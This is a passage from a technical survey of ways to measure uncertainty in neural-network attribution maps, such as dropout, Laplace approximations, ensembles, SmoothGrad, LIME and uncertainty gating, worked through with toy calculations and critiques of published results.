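and it is smallest when both weights equal $1/(2+v)$. A rate of 0.5 therefore gives weights of 0.33 and a spread of 0.33 for each feature, and a rate of 0.2 gives weights of 0.44 and a spread of 0.22. Neither is close to 0.71. More training data would not help, because $t^2$ multiplies the whole expression and drops out of the solution. At a rate of 0.5 the sampled predictions for (1, 1) have a standard deviation of 0.47 however many examples there are, when the posterior allows only 0.03. A quarter of the draws switch off both inputs and return a blank map.

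Turning dropout on in a network trained without it is a different procedure from sampling a network trained with it. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) tried both in a study of voltage faults that also circulates as *A Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explanations in Power Quality Disturbance Classification*. With dropout disabled, the dropout-trained network's single map placed 67.0% of its total score inside the known fault, against 64.1% for the original classifier. Sampling maps from the dropout-trained network and taking each point's 5th percentile raised that network's share by only another 1.35 percentage points. Comparing the sampled maps directly with the original classifier's map would therefore credit sampling with an improvement that came mostly from retraining.

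Monte Carlo DropConnect sets individual weights to zero instead of whole units, so a unit can lose its connection to one unit in the next layer and keep its connection to another. In a layer that connects 100 units to 50 others, dropout makes 100 random choices per draw and DropConnect makes 5,000. For the toy unit, the two methods are equivalent because each input has only one weight. DropConnect takes the same amount of computation as dropout and also requires choosing a rate.

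### Flipout

Variational methods learn how much each weight should vary. Flipout, the version that Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye tested, gives every weight a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation, so training has to find two numbers per weight. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{W \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid x, W)\big]$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much $q$ differs from the prior $p(W)$. It penalises Gaussians that are much narrower than the prior. The second term is the ordinary loss, averaged over networks drawn from $q$, where each draw gives one value for every weight. It favours narrow Gaussians around weights that fit the data.

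Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye print the divergence with the prior first. This is presumably a slip, since the bound that the loss approximates needs $q$ first. In the toy case, the correct order gives each weight a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1001}$, or about 0.03, while the printed order gives about 0.19. Even with the correct order, each weight's distribution is more than twenty times too narrow. Under the posterior, $w_1$ can rise a long way as long as $w_2$ falls by the same amount, but independent Gaussians cannot represent this. They can keep the sum near 1 only by keeping both weights near 0.5.

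During training, Flipout draws one random perturbation of the weights for each batch and flips its signs differently for each example, so that every example passes through a different network with little extra computation. If software sends the 50 points of an Integrated Gradients path through a Flipout layer as one batch, each point also passes through a different network, and the spread of the explanations comes out too small, as it does when dropout picks new units to drop at every step.

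### The Laplace approximation for a whole network

The Laplace approximation can start from a network that somebody else has already trained. It measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values $\hat\theta$, and puts a Gaussian there that is narrow in steep directions and wide in flat ones:

$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = sC + \lambda I$$

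Here $C$ is the curvature of the loss on the training data, $\lambda$ is the precision (inverse variance) of the prior, and $s$ is an optional scale that equals 1 in the textbook version. Each draw from this Gaussian is one set of weights.

In the toy case the method gives the right answer. The curvature is 1,000 along the sum of the weights and zero along their difference:

$$C = 1000\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

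With $\lambda = 1$, the spread of each feature is 0.71, which matches the posterior. But $\lambda$ alone determines the width in the flat direction, so setting $\lambda = 100$ gives a spread of 0.07 with the same data.

The number of entries in the full matrix is the square of the number of weights. Judging by its layer sizes, the classifier that Chen, Yu and Muttaqi explain has about 164,000 weights, so its full matrix would have about 27 billion entries. For the whole network, they keep only the diagonal. In the toy case, keeping only the diagonal discards the two off-diagonal entries that record the trade-off between the weights, and the spread falls from 0.71 to 0.03, the same as for independent variational Gaussians.

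Their whole-network method also replaces each sampled network with a linear approximation. It takes the class scores of the trained network and adds a correction proportional to the change in the weights:

$$\tilde z_\theta(x) = z_{\hat\theta}(x) + J_{\hat\theta}(x)\,(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

where $J_{\hat\theta}(x)$ holds the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. For gradient maps this would have a side effect. Every unit stays on or off as it was in the trained network, so the maps lose the jumps that real gradient maps can make. If the trained toy weights are (1, −0.999), a draw of (1, −1.001) gives a linearised gradient of (1, −1.001) at (1, 1) instead of (0, 0). A user who wants to know how real alternative networks behave may not consider this an improvement.

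Networks drawn from near one trained solution can still produce different maps. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi show three networks drawn from a Laplace approximation that all correctly classify a waveform with two overlapping faults, a flicker and a sag. One map highlights mostly the sag, another mostly the flicker, and the third highlights both.

### Sampling only the last layer

The last-layer version fixes all the layers before the final one. These layers turn the input into features $\phi_k(x)$ (128 of them in the voltage classifier), and the score of class $c$ is a weighted sum of those features plus a constant. Each draw is a new set of final-layer weights. The final layer has only 2,064 weights, so Chen, Yu and Muttaqi could use the full curvature matrix. They also tried using only its diagonal, and a compromise called KFAC, which represents the matrix with two much smaller ones.

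For a gradient explanation of the raw class score, the restriction has a simple consequence:

$$\nabla_x z_c(x) = \sum_k w_{ck}\, \nabla_x \phi_k(x)$$

Every sampled map is a weighted sum of the same 128 feature maps, and only the weights vary. The Gaussian is centred on the trained weights, so the mean of the distribution is exactly the original network's map, and sampling adds a spread but cannot correct that map. Integrated Gradients behaves the same way. Guided Backpropagation does not, because it blocks negative signals and so its maps are not linear in the weights.

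The method also misses differences in which features networks rely on. Suppose the trained network computes $v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and only $v$ varies. Its gradient at (1, 1) is $(v, 0)$, so $x_2$ always gets a score of 0, even though a network that relied on $x_2$ would have fitted the data equally well.

### NoiseGrad

In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) perturb the trained weights without estimating a posterior. They multiply each weight by its own random number from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, compute the map, repeat this several times and average the results. They designed the method to produce cleaner maps, but one can keep the individual maps and measure their spread. It needs neither additional training nor access to the training data.

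As a rule of thumb, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues raise the noise level $\sigma$ until the network has lost about 5% of its advantage over guessing. For a ten-class network with 90% accuracy, this means accuracy falls to 86%. The rule limits the loss of accuracy but doesn't take into account how many other networks fit the data.

Multiplying weights by noise has another drawback, because a weight of zero stays at zero. If training ended at (1, 0), NoiseGrad gives the first feature a spread of $\sigma$ and the second feature none. Dropout added after training has the same problem. A Laplace approximation centred on (1, 0) with the full curvature matrix and $\lambda = 1$ would give the second feature a score of 0 with a spread of 0.71, so the user would at least see that the score is uncertain.

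### Ensembles and random seeds

An ensemble consists of several networks trained from scratch, so its explanations don't depend on a single trained solution. Chen and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in the random seed. Each stored network provides one draw, and nothing is random at explanation time. A sixth draw would require training another network for 100 passes through the training data. Because all the networks learn from the same examples, the spread of their maps doesn't show how the maps would change with a different training set.

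In the toy case, an ensemble finds the alternatives that NoiseGrad misses, but its spread depends on the starting weights. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, the final maps have a spread of 0.35 per feature, counting only runs in which the unit starts active. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, like the prior, the spread is 0.71 and matches the posterior. With weight decay and enough training, every run would end near (0.5, 0.5) and the spread would almost disappear.

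Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) studied this variation between real networks in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. They trained networks that differed only in the random seed, or in a single training example, and found that networks with similar accuracy often gave the same input noticeably different gradient attributions. They also proved that a classifier's decisions place almost no constraint on its gradients. The idea behind the proof can be seen in a two-class classifier whose score is +10 for one class and −10 for the other. Adding any smooth function $g$ with values between −1 and 1 changes no decisions, because the sign of the score stays the same everywhere, but away from the boundary between the classes the gradient becomes that of $g$. The proof shows only that such differences are possible, so the experiments are needed to show that ordinary training produces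 them.

Their remedy is to combine the predictions of several networks by vote and give no answer when the vote is too close. Both the predictions and the attributions became more consistent from one ensemble to another. But an attribution map averaged over many networks varies less than a map from one network, even if the individual networks still disagree.

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi compared the two kinds of variation on a small scale. They trained two networks with different seeds on synthetic waveforms and tested both on two real recordings of voltage sags. Both networks classified the sags correctly and gave the sag the highest scores, but one put visibly more of its score on normal parts of the waveform. Within each network, the 5th- and 95th-percentile maps from the Laplace approximation looked much alike, so sampling around either network alone would not have shown the difference. But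 this comparison was made by eye on two recordings, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiments of Black, Leino and Fredrikson.

### The width is partly a setting

The table collects the results for the toy unit. Every row uses the same data and the same attribution method, the plain gradient at (1, 1).

| Method | Setting | Mean score per feature | Spread per feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
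| Exact posterior | prior precision 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Laplace, full matrix | prior precision 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Laplace, full matrix | prior precision 100 | about 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Laplace, diagonal | prior precision 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Independent variational Gaussians | prior precision 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Dropout in training and explanation | rate 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Dropout in training and explanation | rate 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
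| NoiseGrad on weights (0.5, 0.5) | noise level 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Ensemble without weight decay | starting weights vary by 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In real networks the settings can matter even more. Chen and colleagues multiplied the diagonal curvature in their Laplace approximation by $s = 1.75 \times 10^{10}$, a number they chose to make the confidence of the sampled networks match the confidence observed on validation data. They explain that the raw diagonal underestimates the curvature of their small network and so makes the Gaussian too wide. Their prior precision was 100, which gives any weight with zero curvature a standard deviation of 0.1. For a weight with a curvature of one millionth, the standard deviation is 0.1 without the scaling and 0.0075 with it. After a correction of ten orders of magnitude, the original claim that the training data determine the width mostly no longer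 holds.

In an earlier version of their study, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi used a scale of $10^{11}$ and a prior precision of $10^5$. They chose both so that the sampled networks would match the trained network in accuracy and predictive uncertainty, a rule that a Gaussian of zero width would satisfy perfectly. The average distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a point's score was 0.117. In the current version, they set the scale to 1 and choose $\lambda$ to favour accurate probabilities on validation data and high uncertainty on a set of auxiliary inputs. The average distance is now 0.827 for the whole-network method. The versions also differ in other ways, including the test signals and the use of the linearised network, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the scale.

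The current version contains a cleaner test, which changes only the rule for choosing $\lambda$, and that choice decided whether sampling appeared to help or harm. With full last-layer curvature and the main rule, the 5th-percentile map had 0.8 percentage points more of its score inside the fault than the single map. With empirical Bayes, which picks the $\lambda$ under which the training data are most probable, it had 1.8 points less than the single map.

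Two approximations can give predictions with similar uncertainty but explanations with very different uncertainty. In the toy case with prior precision 1, predictions at (1, 1) have a standard deviation of 0.03 under the full-matrix Laplace approximation and 0.04 under the diagonal version, so anyone checking only predictions would find the two about equally good. But the spread of their maps is 0.71 for the full-matrix version and 0.03 for the diagonal one.

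A larger spread for one method than for another is therefore weak evidence that its explanations are less certain, since it may only reflect a higher dropout rate. A fair comparison also requires the methods to vary the same amount of the network. In their experiment on Californian house prices, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye applied dropout, DropConnect and Flipout to the last layer only, while the members of their ensemble differed in every layer. If dropout acted on the eight units that feed the output, it could produce at most $2^8 = 256$ different maps for one house. Comparing inputs is safer when the method and all its settings stay fixed. If the maps for one photograph vary three times as much as the maps for another under the same dropout rate, the rate alone can't explain the difference.

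### What the draws cost

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi timed several of these methods on eight processor cores, using occlusion as the attribution method. Each draw requires evaluating 74 versions of the waveform, so 100 draws require 7,400 evaluations. The time these take depends on what varies between draws.

| Method | Seconds for 5 draws | Seconds for 100 draws | Preparation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
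| Ensemble of five | 0.59 | – | four extra training runs |
| Dropout added after training | 0.60 | 10.5 | none |
| Dropout in training and explanation | 0.78 | 13.5 | training with dropout |
| Laplace, whole network | 1.54 | 27.7 | 3,765 seconds |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.11 | 0.11 | 25 to 384 seconds |

A single occlusion map from the original network took 0.125 seconds. The preparation times for Laplace include measuring the curvature on 11,800 training signals, which requires access to the training data, but exclude the search for $\lambda$. The whole-network version is the slowest because each evaluation needs a derivative calculation for the linear correction. Last-layer sampling takes almost no time because the network computes the 128 features of all 74 waveforms once, and each draw only multiplies them by a new set of final weights.

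Gradient methods would not get the same saving. A new final layer changes the gradient that is passed back through the earlier layers, so each draw needs its own backward pass through the whole network. One can instead compute the gradient maps of all 128 features once and combine them with new weights for every draw. This takes 128 backward passes for the plain gradient and 6,400 for Integrated Gradients with 50 steps. It is slower than the direct method at 100 draws, where the direct method needs 100 and 5,000 passes, but faster at 1,000 draws, where the direct method needs 1,000 and 50,000.

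The 7,400 dropout evaluations took 10.5 seconds, or 1.4 milliseconds each. If a forward and a backward pass together take two to three times as long as a forward pass alone, 100 plain gradients would take roughly 0.3 to 0.4 seconds on the same machine, and 100 Integrated Gradients maps would take roughly 14 to 21 seconds. Guided Backpropagation should take about as long as the plain gradient. An ensemble of five would need only 5 passes for plain gradients or 250 for Integrated Gradients, which would take about a second or less, but it requires training four more networks first. The linearised whole-network Laplace method would be slower than dropout for gradients too, because its correction term already contains a derivative with respect to the weights, which would have to be differentiated again with respect to the input.

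## Varying the input, the explanation method or the class compared

Sampling weights shows how an explanation map would change with a different network. One can also keep a single trained network and vary the input, the random choices inside the explanation method, or the class that the explanation contrasts with the prediction. Each approach produces a set of maps, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel. The map of standard deviations can look much like one from an ensemble of networks, but it measures how sensitive the explanation is to whatever was varied, not to the network's weights.

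### Noise added to the input

Plain gradient maps of photographs look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the whole image. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested that this happens because the derivatives fluctuate with very small changes to the input. They gradually changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the derivatives changed a great deal.

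Their remedy is to average the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Write $g_c(x)$ for the gradient of the score for class $c$ at the image $x$. With $n$ noisy copies, the SmoothGrad map is

$$\bar{g}_c(x) = \frac{g_c(x + \epsilon_1) + \dots + g_c(x + \epsilon_n)}{n}$$

where each $\epsilon_k$ is a fresh array of Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of the input, rather than adding noise to the weights as NoiseGrad does. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps when the standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$, was 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, since nobody knows what the correct map looks like. The same averaging works with Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation in place of the plain gradient.

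A cleaner picture isn't necessarily more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the scattered pixels might matter to the network, in which case averaging would hide real information. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad with similar settings, still describes this as uncertain. The result also depends on when the signs are dropped. Smilkov and colleagues average signed gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines SmoothGrad as an average of absolute values. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, the first version gives it a score of 0 and the second a score of 1.

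SmoothGrad keeps only the mean of the noisy maps, while a related method, VarGrad, keeps their variance. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines both methods for any underlying explanation. Only the input noise is random, so the variance shows how much the map would change if the image were slightly different.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, worked out what this variance depends on. For a smooth function and a small $\sigma$, the main term of their series is

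$$\mathrm{Var}_i \approx \sigma^2 \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial^2 S_c}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\right)^2$$

VarGrad measures how quickly the gradient changes, not the gradient itself, so an important feature can have a VarGrad value of zero. For example, if the class score is $100x_1$, the first feature has a gradient of 100 everywhere, and the variance of that gradient is zero. With unlimited noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad's average is exactly the gradient blurred by a Gaussian, and the series that Seo and colleagues derive for SmoothGrad is the Taylor expansion of that blur. The lack of a smoothing term in the series therefore doesn't support their conclusion that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient.

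In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only when the noise switches some unit on or off. The two toy networks discussed earlier, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, fit the same data equally well. At the input (1, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 practically never switches either unit off, so each network's map is the same for every noisy copy. A user with only one of these networks would see a steady map and have no sign that the other network exists.

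The same noise can also produce a spread in the explanations when the weights are known exactly. At (0.05, 0.05), it switches off the first network in 31% of the copies, which gives the explanation's value for $x_1$ a standard deviation of 0.46. Drawing more copies doesn't reduce this spread. It only reduces the error in the average, which is about 0.065 for 50 copies.

### Random perturbations in LIME

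LIME also perturbs the input, but it fits a linear model to the network's outputs instead of averaging gradients. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME converge to the same explanation as the number of perturbations grows. The connection is an identity for Gaussian noise:

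$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon\, f(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

The left side is SmoothGrad's average, and the right side is the slope of the best linear fit to the outputs at the noisy inputs. The spreads of the two methods still behave differently, because one SmoothGrad draw is the gradient at a single noisy copy of the input, while one LIME draw is a complete run that combines hundreds or thousands of perturbations. The spread between LIME runs therefore shrinks towards zero as each run uses more perturbations.

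Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, list three sources of uncertainty in LIME:

- the random choice of perturbations;
- the settings, such as the number of perturbations and how far they reach from the input;
- differences between data points in how believable the explanations make the model look.

Only the first source is random. The settings are choices, and the differences between data points may be real.

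In one experiment, they created artificial data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six regions, each with a different linear rule. Within each region, three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, picked one point per region, ran LIME 100 times on each point and counted how often each feature made the top three. In several regions, LIME mostly picked the features that separate the regions and missed the ones that determined the label locally. When they cut the reach of the perturbations to a tenth for one of these points, LIME found the right three features. More runs at the default setting would not have corrected the error, because the setting caused it.

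Zhang and colleagues also ran LIME on a text classifier with 92% accuracy. For one document, all 100 runs picked the same three relevant words ("crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom"), while for another the chosen words had little to do with the topic. In a third test, they trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. LIME consistently picked the same five features, including race and age, in 50 runs on each of two defendants. Zhang and colleagues consider these explanations trustworthy because they varied so little. But agreement between runs shows only that each run used enough perturbations, not whether another equally accurate forest would rely on race or whether COMPAS itself does.

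### Credible intervals for LIME and KernelSHAP

Repeating LIME 100 times is expensive. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate the variation from a single run by treating LIME's linear fit as a Bayesian regression. They do the same for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model with different weights on the perturbations. For each perturbed input $z$, they model the network's output as

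$$y = \phi^T z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the vector of feature scores and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of the perturbation $z$, which for LIME is larger when $z$ is closer to the original input. With a Gaussian prior on $\phi$, the posterior has a simple formula. The posterior mean is the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP explanation, and the posterior width gives a credible interval for each score. Slack and colleagues call the LIME and KernelSHAP versions BayesLIME and BayesSHAP.

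The posterior here is over the coefficients of the linear model, while the network's weights stay fixed. The interval indicates how far the scores might move if LIME had used many more perturbations, and Slack and colleagues prove that its width goes to zero as the number of perturbations grows. The error term $\epsilon$ doesn't vanish, because it also measures how badly a linear model fits the network near the input. With many perturbations, the intervals can therefore be very narrow even when the linear model is a poor approximation of the network.

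The width also tells users how long to run the method. If $S$ initial perturbations have an average weight $\bar\pi$ and a weighted squared error $s^2$, the number of additional perturbations needed is

$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\, (W/1.96)^2} - S$$

for a 95% interval. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but the formula gives an interval of the estimate plus or minus $W$, so the full width is $2W$. With $s^2 = 0.04$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$ and $S = 200$, a $W$ of 0.05 takes 292 more perturbations and a $W$ of 0.025 takes about 1,770 more. On images of the handwritten digit 4, the requirement ranged from 200 to 20,000 depending on the image and the precision, so no single default suits every input.

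To test the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 perturbations and checked how often they contained the scores computed from 10,000 perturbations. A 95% interval should contain the score 95% of the time. Across two tables of personal data, four kinds of photograph and seven digits, the rate was 91.4 to 97.2% for BayesLIME and 87.9 to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. This is good evidence that the intervals describe the sampling error. The reference scores came from the same network, so the test can't detect uncertainty about the weights.

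The two toy networks show the difference. When LIME switches features on and off at (1, 1), each network's output is exactly linear in the switches, so BayesLIME would soon score $x_1$ near 1 for the first network and near 0 for the second, with almost no uncertainty in either score. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that LIME works from point predictions and ignores the model's own uncertainty. If BayesLIME were run on every network in an ensemble, its variances would estimate the explainer's share of the total variance without repeated runs on each network.

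### Contrasting the prediction with other classes

Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *VOICE*, get a set of maps from one network and one image without any randomness. They start from contrastive explanations, which ask why the network chose class $P$ and not some other class $Q$, and they measure how much the answer depends on $Q$. The name stands for "variance of induced contrastive explanations". The method works as follows:

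1. Run the image through the network and record the predicted class $P$.
2. List the classes whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold. Prabhushankar and AlRegib use 0.00001 for all their pictures.
3. For each listed class $Q$, compute a map with a gradient method such as Grad-CAM, but start the backward pass from a loss $J(P, Q)$ instead of the score for $P$.
4. Take the variance of these maps at each pixel and normalise the result.

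The loss is cross-entropy, the one commonly used in training. If it takes the usual form $-\log p_Q$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $z_k$ is its raw score, the plain gradient for contrast class $Q$ is

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_Q$$

The sum is the same for every $Q$, so the variance comes only from the gradients $\nabla_x z_Q$ across the listed classes. For example, a fixed network that gives classes A, B and C the scores $2x_1$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ predicts A with a probability of 0.58 at (1, 1). The contrastive map is (0.36, 0.21) for B and (1.36, −0.79) for C, so each feature has a standard deviation of 0.5. The networks $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ also gave 0.5 for each feature, but that spread came from a choice between two networks. Here a single network has known weights, and the spread arises because the scores for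 B and C depend on different features. If C fell below the threshold, only one map would remain and the spread would be zero.

The variance also gives every listed class the same weight, whether its probability is 0.3 or 0.00002. Prabhushankar and AlRegib state that they estimate the uncertainty of the explanation method applied to the network, not that of the network or the data.

They summarise the normalised variance map $u$ with two numbers. The first is its overlap with the ordinary explanation $m$, known as intersection over union (IoU). It counts the pixels above a threshold $t$ in both maps and divides by the number above it in at least one:

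$$\mathrm{IoU}_t = \frac{|u \cap m|}{|u \cup m|}$$

A high overlap means that the explanation highlights the same pixels on which the contrastive maps disagree. The second number is a signal-to-noise ratio, the mean of $u$ divided by its standard deviation, both taken over all pixels. Despite the name, Prabhushankar and AlRegib take a high value as a sign of uncertainty, because it means that the variance is spread evenly over the image. Neither number measures how large the variance is, since making every variance ten times larger would leave the normalised map and both numbers unchanged.

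Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested six networks and four explanation methods on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The table gives some of their results with $t = 0.1$. Grad-CAM++ is a later variant of Grad-CAM, VGG-16 is a convolutional network, and Swin is a more accurate network of a newer type.

| Network and method | IoU, correct predictions | IoU, wrong predictions | Signal-to-noise, correct | Signal-to-noise, wrong |
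| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 0.394 | 0.523 | 0.788 | 0.954 |
| VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.368 | 0.400 |
| VGG-16, SmoothGrad | 0.308 | 0.449 | 0.874 | 1.096 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.715 | 0.752 | 0.866 | 1.012 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM++ | 0.211 | 0.181 | 0.961 | 1.081 |
| Swin, Guided Backpropagation | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.256 | 0.271 |

The signal-to-noise ratio was higher for wrong predictions in all 24 combinations, and the overlap was higher in 22. Both exceptions involved Swin. For Grad-CAM++, the exception disappeared once the threshold $t$ reached 0.4. Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute this to the coarse 7 by 7 grid behind the map. Their explanation is plausible, but they varied the threshold after seeing the exception, so the result is not an independent test of it. They also warn against comparing the overlap between methods, because Guided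 Backpropagation highlights so few pixels that its overlap is always low.

The pattern is consistent, but its cause is unclear. Networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so more classes should pass the probability threshold and contribute maps to the variance. The two numbers may therefore partly reflect the number of rival classes, which one can count from the predicted probabilities without computing any maps. Testing this would require comparing correct and wrong predictions with the same number of rivals or the same confidence.

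### Explanations of disturbed inputs

Researchers can also add noise to the input to test an existing distribution of explanations. Chen and colleagues added noise to 7,214 voltage waveforms and compared the occlusion maps from their ensemble of five networks before and after. The table shows the results for the 3,366 waveforms in the seven classes where the fault is hard to locate.

| Disturbance | Correlation of mean maps | Overlap of top-ranked points | Average shift in scores |
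| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise at 30 dB | 0.287 | 0.274 | 0.497 |
| Noise at 20 dB | 0.112 | 0.212 | 0.562 |
| Amplitude raised by 5% | 0.658 | 0.492 | 0.115 |
| Amplitude lowered by 5% | 0.698 | 0.514 | 0.090 |
| Shifted by +4 points | 0.818 | 0.701 | 0.007 |
| Shifted by −4 points | 0.815 | 0.729 | 0.006 |

Noise at 20 dB has a hundredth of the signal's power, or about a tenth of its amplitude. Adding it made the mean maps almost unrelated to the originals and reduced their overlap with the known fault by 0.104. The shifts moved the waveform by 4 of its 640 points, a sixteenth of a cycle, and Chen and colleagues shifted the maps back before comparing them.

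The last column shows a Wasserstein distance. To calculate it at each point of the waveform, sort the five scores before and after the disturbance, pair them in order and average the differences. The distance measures how far the distribution moved, not how wide it is. If all five scores at a point rose by 0.5, the distance would be 0.5 but the standard deviation would not change. The members of an ensemble can all produce one map for the clean waveform and a quite different map for the noisy one, and neither spread map would show the change.

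The columns can disagree because correlation ignores scale. After a time shift, the scores moved by less than 0.01 on average, but the correlation was only about 0.82. This can happen if many scores are close to zero, because small changes can then alter the shape of the map. For noise, the large shift in scores suggests that the networks' probabilities changed substantially. Chen and colleagues don't report how many noisy waveforms the ensemble still classified correctly, so the new maps may partly reflect networks that the noise caused to misclassify the fault.

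### Using prediction uncertainty to flag unstable maps

A single map doesn't show whether a little noise would change it. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) propose checking how uncertain the prediction is before computing any explanation. If the uncertainty exceeds a chosen threshold, the user either switches to a more thorough explanation method or goes without an explanation.

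Their image test used a small network that classifies photographs of tomato leaves as healthy or as having one of two diseases. They took 100 images and added noise at seven levels, from zero to 0.2 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. They measured prediction uncertainty as the variance of the class probabilities over 50 dropout passes. For stability, they computed Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps and measured each map's structural similarity to the map of the clean image. They then averaged uncertainty and stability over the images at each noise level and calculated the rank correlation between the two averages across the seven levels. Average uncertainty rose and average stability fell at every step up in noise, so the correlation was −1.0 for both methods.

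A perfect correlation sounds stronger than it is. It comes from seven pairs of averages, and any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions as noise increases will produce it. At zero noise, the comparison for Integrated Gradients is between a map and itself, so that level has the highest stability by construction. More importantly, a gate has to choose between individual images, and averages don't show whether it would choose well. Here is a made-up case:

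| | Uncertainty, low noise | Uncertainty, high noise | Stability, low noise | Stability, high noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Image B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The averages have a correlation of −1, but at both noise levels the more uncertain image has the more stable map, so a gate would reject the wrong image. The correlation is also weaker evidence when there are fewer levels. Mikriukov and colleagues used only three strengths for one of the deliberate attacks in their experiments with tabular data. Three pairs have four possible rank correlations, and a random order gives −1 one time in six.

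A second test on tabular data does compare individual cases. Mikriukov and colleagues sorted the test cases for a random forest into three groups by prediction uncertainty and added the same noise to 50 cases from each. On three datasets and at three noise levels, the SHAP explanations were most stable in the least uncertain group and clearly least stable in the most uncertain one. This is much better support for the gate, but it covers only SHAP and random forests. For the gradient maps, they show individual leaves from the two extremes of uncertainty, and the maps of the uncertain leaves degraded more.

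They also tested the effect of rejecting the more uncertain half of the cases. They counted an explanation as stable if its ranking of features had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.7 with the original ranking. Their precision and recall figures imply that, without rejection, 64% of explanations were stable for the wine data, 81% for beans and 88% for rice. Among the cases kept after rejection, the figures were 73.5%, 99.6% and 100%. Some of this gain may come from rejecting the noisier copies, since the test pooled ten noise levels and calculated the uncertainty after adding the noise. In one setting, a neural network explained with LIME on the wine data, rejection slightly lowered average stability, from 0.747 to 0.725.

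Mikriukov and colleagues argue that the gate also selects more faithful explanations. When they replaced SHAP's highest-ranked features with typical values, the predictions changed more for the certain cases than for the uncertain ones. But they measured the change in log-odds, a scale on which confident predictions lie far from zero. Those predictions have more room to fall, so they might change more even if the explanations were equally faithful.

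Whether a gate saves time depends on the explanation method. If it rejects a fraction $\nu$ of the cases, the cost relative to explaining everything is

$$q = \frac{m}{d} + (1 - \nu)$$

where $m$ is the cost of estimating the uncertainty and $d$ is the cost of one explanation. LIME with 5,000 perturbations and 50 dropout passes gives 0.51 at a rejection rate of one half. Gradient methods are much cheaper, so they gain less. If a forward and a backward pass together cost two to three forward passes, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps gives 0.83 to 1.0. SmoothGrad with 20 copies gives 1.33 to 1.75, which means that the gate costs more than explaining every image.

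The gate also relies on disagreement between predictions. The two toy networks agree at (1, 1), so the gate would let that input through for an ensemble of the two. That result would be correct for stability under small amounts of noise, but the two maps would still highlight different features.

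## Summarising the distribution: averages, spread, percentiles and clusters

A hundred maps of one photograph are too many to look at, so researchers condense them into one or two. A small example, in which five sampled networks each score the same three pixels, shows what each summary loses.

| Network | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 |
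| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

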